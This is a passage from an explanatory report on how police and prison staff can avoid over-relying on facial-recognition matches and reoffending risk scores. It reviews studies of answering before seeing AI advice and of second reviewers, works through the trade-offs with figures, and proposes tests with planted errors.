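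The result depends on only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, so it may partly reflect something about the students in those cases. It fits Fogliato and colleagues' finding that people's final estimates of reoffending were closer to the score when they had answered before seeing it. But Spillner and colleagues also cite a study of veterinary radiologists in which answering first made participants less likely to agree with the AI. That study has the advantage of using professionals, though agreeing less often does not necessarily mean accepting fewer mistakes.

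Remedies can also affect each other. In the dropout experiment, explanations were associated with higher reported trust among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction, but with slightly lower trust among people who saw it immediately. A prison service that plans to use both remedies should therefore test them together. It should measure both decisions and opinions, because people's reported trust was only weakly related to how often they agreed with the AI.

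If the detective's first answer differs from the software's, her force could send the pair to a colleague instead of asking her to reconsider. This would preserve her independent judgement but take more staff time.

### Prompts that force reflection

Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice is a "cognitive forcing function", a design feature meant to make them think before they accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such features in 2021, including making people wait for the advice and letting them decide whether to see it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features made people accept wrong advice less often, but also correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The task used photographs of food, so the results may not carry over to police or prison work.

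Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the software errs. Suppose a prompt lowers the share of wrong recommendations people accept from 50 to 40 per cent, and the share of right ones from 90 to 85 per cent. If the software is right in 60 of 100 cases, the prompt prevents four mistakes and causes three. If it is right in 95, the prompt prevents half a mistake on average and causes nearly five.

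With the better software, the prompt would be worth using only if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. A police force might reasonably take that view of false matches, because they can lead to innocent people being detained. The case for the prompt is weaker with risk scores, because ratings that are too low or too high can both do serious harm.

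Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer first only when the AI is unsure. This would reduce how often people reject good recommendations for no reason. But it would not help with false matches that have a high similarity score, which a detective is probably least likely to question.

### A second reviewer

The AI Act's requirement that two people confirm an identification will help most if they make different mistakes. Estévez Almenzar's comparison of human and machine errors gives some reason to think they might, because people who judged the same case that the machine had got wrong agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. But these people were laypeople who saw neither the software's answers nor each other's.

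The volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment, who did see an answer, accepted 25 per cent of the pairs of strangers labelled "same" and 72 per cent of the genuine pairs with that label. If two such people judged each pair independently and both had to confirm it, they would accept about 6 per cent of the false matches, but only 52 per cent of the genuine ones. Adding a second reviewer could therefore protect many innocent people, but also lose many correct identifications.

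In practice, the second reviewer would probably catch fewer false matches than this, because some strangers look alike to almost everybody. Suppose that half of the false matches are close lookalikes, and that each reviewer accepts 40 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer still accepts 25 per cent overall, but both accept the same false match in 8.5 per cent of cases. For close lookalikes, which a search of a large database is likely to produce, the figure is 16 per cent.

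The second reviewer should not know the software's score or her colleague's decision. If she receives only pairs that a colleague has confirmed, she can guess the expected answer. Her force could mix in pairs that colleagues have rejected and pairs known to show different people. Neither of these experiments used police officers or had a second person check a match that someone else had already confirmed.

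### What an employer could test

Before introducing a system, a police force could randomly divide its detectives into groups with different training or screens, and give every group the same cases. The cases should include some that the software actually got wrong, and detectives should have no more time than they would at work. The force would count how many wrong recommendations each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. If results varied as much as they did in the onboarding experiment, the force would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy. Smaller forces could run the test together.

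A benefit measured on the day of training may fade. Estévez Almenzar's participants worked for about ten minutes, and she leaves open whether the benefits of onboarding last into later sessions. To find out, a police force could place cases with known answers in the normal workload, as White and colleagues suggest, and compare the results a month and a year after training.

Suppose a unit carries out 10,000 searches a year, and 100 of them are tests in which every candidate is wrong. If detectives confirm somebody in 20 of the tests, the true rate of false confirmations in such searches is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. That would reveal a serious problem in the unit, but if it has 20 detectives, each would see about five tests a year, far too few to judge anyone individually.

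Detectives should know that some searches are tests, but not which ones. Tests should be rare, because frequent false matches would make detectives more suspicious than usual. Telling detectives the correct answer after each test would give them feedback they seldom get in their work.

Decisions about reoffending are harder to test in this way, because the outcome of an old case does not show whether the original score was reasonable. A prison service could instead plant an error by taking a closed file from another region, calculating the score with another man's convictions, and asking a psychologist to review it. The score would then be wrong whatever the prisoner later did. Other psychologists would review the same file with the correctly calculated score, to show how often they change a score when no error has been planted. This would test whether psychologists notice faulty information,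 but not whether they recognise when a correctly calculated score is misleading.

Employers should also test the software separately from the people who use it. Running the same set of known face pairs through it every month, and after each update, could reveal a fault without relying on detectives to notice it. The set would need new photographs from time to time, because old ones might not reveal errors on pictures from a new camera. If accuracy fell sharply, the force could stop using the software until the supplier fixed the problem, instead of relying on a notice to make detectives more careful.
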